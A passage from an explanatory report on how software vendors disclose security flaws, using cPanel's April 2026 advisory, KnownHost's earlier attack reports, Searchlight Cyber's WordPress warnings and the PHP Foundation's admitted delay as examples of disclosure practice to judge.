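| How urgent is this? | The possible harm, the conditions an attacker needs, and whether attacks have begun |
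| How do I fix it? | The fixed version, where to get it, and how to confirm that it is running |
| What if I can't update? | A workaround, what it disables, and what it leaves exposed |
| Has someone already broken in? | Signs of an attack and the earliest date to check |
| What happens next? | The date of the next update and a contact for questions |

cPanel, whose software hosting companies use to manage websites, did several of these things well in its April 2026 notice. cPanel (2026) published a timeline of its actions and a tool that looked for signs of a break-in, then corrected the tool when it produced false alarms. The vendor of a grid controller would also have to state whether installing the fix requires a restart, because that determines whether the utility needs an outage.

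### Judging a disclosure from outside

An outsider can begin by comparing the vendor's dates with those from other sources. cPanel confirmed its flaw at 10:47 on 27 April and released fixed versions at 16:19 the next day. It called this about 28 hours, but its own times give 29 and a half. The error is trivial and the repair was fast, but what happened before 27 April is a more serious question. webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026) reports that the hosting company KnownHost said it had seen attempted attacks as early as 23 February, 64 days before the public advisory.

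Operators who checked their records back only to 27 April could therefore have missed a break-in. KnownHost's chief executive advised anyone who had not restricted access during those two months to treat their systems as possibly compromised. The old attempts don't prove that cPanel was slow, because KnownHost might have recognised them only after reading the advisory.

Who receives an early warning, and why, also matters. When the security company Searchlight Cyber found a serious flaw in WordPress, a program for building websites, it gave its customers a warning and a workaround two days before the public fix on 17 July 2026. It also gave everyone a tool for checking their sites, and automatic updates protected many of them, but millions remained vulnerable after the release. Searchlight Cyber's early warnings to its own customers are harder to defend than PHP's, because PHP's went to companies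 that could protect other people's sites.

For Anthropic's reports, outsiders can use the ledger to measure the time between each finding's discovery and its publication. The ledger does not show whether operators learned of the flaws in time to protect themselves, so a good reviewer would also ask them.

Honesty about mistakes matters a lot, though it is harder to measure. The PHP Foundation published its account on the day of the emergency release and admitted that one flaw had been known since 2024. Without that admission, the public record would have begun on 11 August, and the two-year delay would have looked like a ten-week repair. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Foundation also asked the companies that depend on PHP to pay for security work. The Foundation has since changed its procedures so that a dispute over a difficult fix reaches its leaders much sooner.
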